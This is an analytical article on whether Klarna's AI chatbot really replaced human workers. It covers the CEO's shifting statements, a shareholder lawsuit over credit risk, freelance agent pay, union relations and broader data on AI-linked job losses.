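A shareholder lawsuit against Klarna is also about something other than its AI claims. Dilip Nayak filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York on 22 December 2025 against Klarna, its directors and its underwriters. He alleges that the defendants understated the risk of lending to people who borrow for small purchases such as fast food deliveries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Klarna IPO Lowballed Burrito Loan Model’s Risk, Suit Says* (2025). In the complaint, published as Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violation of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), he challenges four passages in the prospectus, all about credit risk. His central allegation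 is that Klarna knew or should have known that it would soon have to set aside much more for bad loans. Two months after the listing, Klarna reported provisions of $235 million for a single quarter and a net loss of $95 million.

Nayak does not challenge what Klarna wrote about AI and its workforce. One of the four passages praises Klarna's credit models, but Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the company did not use much AI in lending decisions. In November 2026, SueWallSt's *KLAR SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026), an advertisement for clients and not a lawsuit, invited investors to come forward about possible claims after Klarna reported a third-quarter loss of about $0.19 per share.

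The lack of a case over AI does not clear Siemiatkowski of exaggerating. Shareholders usually sue after bad news pushes the share price down, and no comparable drop has followed a revelation about Klarna's AI. Nayak's complaint is also based on the registration documents, where Klarna was careful about AI, and leaves out the interviews where Siemiatkowski made his boldest claims.

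## How Klarna became a cautionary case about AI and jobs

Siemiatkowski himself supplied the evidence his critics quote most. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers always to be able to reach a human, and Klarna planned to recruit people for this. The Star carried Bloomberg's report as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

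Klarna began recruiting with a pilot of two agents. Siemiatkowski compared the arrangement to Uber because the agents could log in and work remotely. He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers, who would eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced agents.

In the same interview, he predicted that Klarna would keep shrinking through attrition, from 3,000 employees to about 2,500 within a year, and he thought better technology would probably speed up the decline. Ivanova reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from taking on the freelance agents. The decline slowed instead. In June 2026, he told Semafor in *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026) that the workforce was about 2,700, which was 10% lower than 13 months earlier.

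### What had lowered the quality

Siemiatkowski's remark was more ambiguous than most of the coverage suggested. He could have been blaming either of the two steps Klarna had taken to save money on customer service, which were outsourcing the work and later giving much of it to a chatbot. About a week later, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, he complained on the Big Technology podcast that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge" and followed rigid templates. He told Semafor that people had wrongly taken him to mean that the AI was bad.

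Siemiatkowski's September remark to Reuters is harder to read that way. He admitted that Klarna had "over-indexed", which Reuters presented as a comment about AI and cost-cutting, and added that the company had been trying to "course correct" for six months. Business Day reported that Klarna had more than two dozen open positions at the time.

By then Klarna had also moved some of its own staff into customer support. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relayed a Business Insider report based on accounts from three employees. Klarna told people in marketing, engineering, legal, operations and analytics that their roles were "no longer a priority", put them in its talent pool and gave many of them customer service work, though the exact number is unknown. They stayed on the payroll while they waited for a new role, but Klarna could let them go if it found nothing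 suitable, according to Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*.

The transfers suggest that customer service needed more people who knew the company, but they are little evidence of whether AI had failed in those employees' previous departments. Klarna moved them because it no longer wanted their old work done, or no longer wanted people to do it, which is compatible with Siemiatkowski's claim that AI was making jobs unnecessary.

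### The reply in Big Technology

On 16 May 2025 Siemiatkowski told the newsletter Big Technology that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He said the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, which he equated to the work of about 800 people, and was starting to take on harder cases, such as telling customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service. The new human agents, he said, would take over conversations that Klarna had outsourced. He admitted that he had been too optimistic about timing, and put himself in "the Elon Musk box" of people who promise in three months what will probably take three years.

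His figures seem inconsistent with the original ones. In February 2024 Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 each. The May 2025 figures imply about 1,600 errands per agent. An errand may take more than one conversation, and harder cases take longer, so both estimates could be right. But the rise from 700 to 800 agents does not mean that the chatbot was having more conversations.

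Klarna also said that the chatbot's satisfaction scores still matched those of human agents. If those were the outsourced agents Siemiatkowski had just criticised, matching them is a fairly low standard. That would also explain how he could defend the chatbot and complain about quality in the same month.

Outside assessments were mixed. Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tested the chatbot in 2024 and found it "underwhelming", Ivanova reported. It recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person, though he praised it for not making things up. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said customers complained of generic answers and called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Siemiatkowski said the chatbot had by then saved $60 million. Both claims could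 be true, because a chatbot can save money on simple questions while frustrating customers who have complicated ones.

Klarna may also have found it unusually easy to save money. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had not been especially good at phone menus and FAQs, and March concluded that the chatbot's results were less impressive than they first looked. Many customers only wanted to know whether they had paid. A company that already answers such questions in its app would save less by installing the same chatbot.

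### The "Klarna Effect" and the 700 who never came back

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, named the episode "The Klarna Effect". In *AI, layoffs, productivity and The Klarna Effect*, he applies the term to companies that boast too early about what AI can do and then announce that they are hiring people again. He dates Klarna's reversal to February 2025, probably because of a post in which Siemiatkowski wrote that in a world of AI "nothing will be as valuable as humans".

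Klarna fits the first half of the definition better than the second. Marcus describes it as one of the first companies to announce major AI layoffs, but Klarna announced none. A clearer example is the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which decided in the summer of 2025 to replace 45 call-centre roles with voice bots. Fisher wrote that customers flooded the bank with unresolved problems and that it was rehiring staff within days.

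The popular story that Klarna fired 700 people, gave their work to a chatbot and then had to hire them back mixes up separate events. On 28 February 2024, the day after the chatbot announcement, The Next Web (2024) pointed out that Klarna had laid off about the same number of people in 2022, citing inflation and economic uncertainty. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* treated this coincidence as cause and effect, saying that those layoffs made way for AI. Futurism wrote that Klarna was scrambling to rehire the full-time workers and contractors it had "confidently axed". In June 2026, Semafor's interviewer still told Siemiatkowski that Klarna had cut jobs in 2024, replaced them with chatbots and backtracked.

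He called that "actually incorrect", and the record supports him on the main point, which is that no group of 700 people left because of AI and came back. The people laid off in 2022 were not the outsourced agents behind the 2024 figure, and the rehiring began with two freelancers.

Siemiatkowski's own account goes too far in the other direction. He told Semafor that none of the outsourced agents lost their jobs and that they "just went and did other jobs for other companies", but he has published nothing from the contractors to show where the agents went.

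The simpler story also appears in reference material. OECD's *Klarna CEO Warns AI-Driven Job Losses May Trigger Recession* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole fall from 5,500 employees to 3,000 to AI. Software wrote the summary, and the page carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as the organisation's official view.

### Two lessons that conflict

Some commentators conclude that AI replaced people at Klarna and did the work badly. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group, for instance, told CX Dive that Klarna had perhaps underestimated what it would lose by pursuing savings, and that AI should support human agents instead of replacing them. Others, such as Fabian Stephany, who points to overhiring, conclude that AI was mostly an excuse.

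These lessons conflict if they are about the same jobs. If a chatbot took over an agent's work and customers got worse service, AI did replace that agent. But if Klarna would have cut the job anyway and only blamed AI, any fall in quality came from having fewer people and isn't evidence that AI does the work badly.

The claims that Klarna's chatbot did its work poorly and that AI played little part in the company's staff cuts can both be true, because they concern different groups. The chatbot clearly took over work from outsourced agents, and it may have handled some of it poorly. Klarna's own staff numbers fell through attrition, much of it before the chatbot existed, so AI may have been a minor cause there. Treating "Klarna's jobs" as a single group leads people to use the failures of a customer service chatbot to explain cuts in marketing.

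Both lessons leave out a third group, the many customer service agents Klarna once employed itself. Klarna outsourced most of their work in September 2022, according to *All on the Unionen board gone from Klarna*, an investigation by Arbetsvärlden, a Swedish magazine about working life. The contractors offered jobs to some of the staff, and Klarna offered others money to leave. This helps explain why the company lost about 1,900 people in 2022 but laid off only about 700. Leggett's complaint that Klarna let go of service staff with valuable knowledge may well be justified, but if so, most of them probably left because of outsourcing, at least two months before ChatGPT came out.

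### Labour conditions and the unions

Klarna hires the new agents as freelancers. In an early version of its *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* advertisement, it offered native Swedish speakers 400 kronor an hour, about $41 at the time, with bonuses that could raise the rate to 1,000. In June 2026, Klarna advertised for speakers of a dozen languages at the same base rate, but described the bonus scheme as "in the works". Applicants must register as self-employed and supply their own computer and headset. Klarna generally expects them to be available for about 100 hours a month, a commitment Uber does not ask of its drivers.

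The pay is lower than it looks, because self-employed people in Sweden pay their own social contributions and get no holiday pay from the client. Allowing for both, paying a self-employed agent 400 kronor an hour costs Klarna about as much as paying an employee 270 to 300 kronor an hour. That is probably still more than most Swedish call centres pay. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that customer satisfaction with these agents was "through the roof", CX Dive reported.

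Payment Expert's *Klarna questioned on use of AI to cut down workforce* set out the main objection in May 2025, that on-demand work without permanent contracts shifts financial risk from the company to the worker. It attributed the criticism to European unions and digital rights campaigners but named none. No Swedish or international union appears to have publicly disputed Siemiatkowski's AI claims or criticised the freelance contracts under its own name.

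Sara Yonadam, who chairs the local branch of the Swedish finance workers' union Finansförbundet, calls AI "super interesting" in the union's article *From Chaos to Collective Bargaining*. The article lists a plan for retraining employees whose work AI replaces among the branch's priorities. She evidently expected AI to replace some work at Klarna, which suggests she did not think the company's AI claims were only an excuse.

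Klarna's earlier conflict with a different union, Unionen, was over collective bargaining and the 2022 job cuts. In a recorded staff meeting in November 2023, Siemiatkowski said that customer service staff had been more engaged in unionising because they had little control over their workload. According to Arbetsvärlden, he added that Klarna was "not that good in that area" and gave this as the reason for outsourcing. Former employees told the magazine that Klarna had pushed out union representatives. Unionen's head of negotiations, Martin Wästfelt, did not conclude that Klarna had meant to violate the right to organise.

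### Evidence from the wider economy

In 2025, US data showed little sign that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. That October, the Budget Lab at Yale University reported that the country's mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than it had over a similar period in the early years of the internet. The lab found no discernible disruption. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region in the summer of 2025 and found that about 40% of service firms were using AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Another 13% expected to do so in the next six.

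Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts announced US job cuts by the reason employers give. In 2025 employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million cuts, or less than 5%. Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some of these companies were presenting ordinary cuts as good news. It reasoned that output per worker would have been growing faster if AI were replacing many workers. That month Forrester also doubted many companies' explanations, but it forecast that AI and automation would eliminate about 6% of US jobs by 2030.

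By late 2026, there was stronger evidence that AI was affecting jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023, compared with 319,000 construction jobs linked to data centres. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the job losses were concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and that only about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October. The average since May 2023 is about 5,000 a month, so a few large announcements probably account for much of the total.

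Counts like these depend on what employers say, so they include layoffs at companies that use AI as an excuse as well as at those that have automated the work. The figure therefore cannot show how common AI-washing is. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, also notes that the bank has not explained how it made the count.

Studies that track employment itself avoid this problem. Faisal cites Stanford research from August 2026 that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

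This evidence cannot settle what happened at Klarna. The company lost about 2,600 jobs in three years, many of them outside the United States, which is far too few to affect national statistics. Because it used a hiring freeze instead of layoffs, it would add nothing to Challenger's count even if AI had caused all of those losses. A national average is also weak evidence about a single company, since AI could be replacing few people nationally and many at Klarna, or the reverse.

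Goldman's research also suggests that AI and financial pressure can both contribute to the same job cut. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. In such cases, the technology makes the jobs unnecessary, but companies wait to cut them until money is short. Klarna could similarly have started its hiring freeze to save money and been able to continue it because of AI.

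### What a 2024 chatbot says about AI in late 2026

The Klarna chatbot that Orosz tested in 2024 ran on models that are now several generations old. Current systems can look up records, use other software and work through a case in many steps, so the early chatbot's failures are weak evidence that today's AI cannot do customer service, although people still cite Klarna to argue this. Siemiatkowski told Semafor that when the AI fails, it is mostly because Klarna has not given it the right information. Better connections to the company's data could fix some of those failures even without a better model.

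Even so, his estimate of the chatbot's output stayed at about 850 agents between November 2025 and June 2026, while models kept improving. Something other than model capability must be limiting the number, such as how many customers contact Klarna by chat, which decisions it lets the chatbot make and how often people ask for a human. He gave the example of a customer who thinks a decision is unfair and will not accept a refusal from a robot, which a more capable model would not necessarily change.
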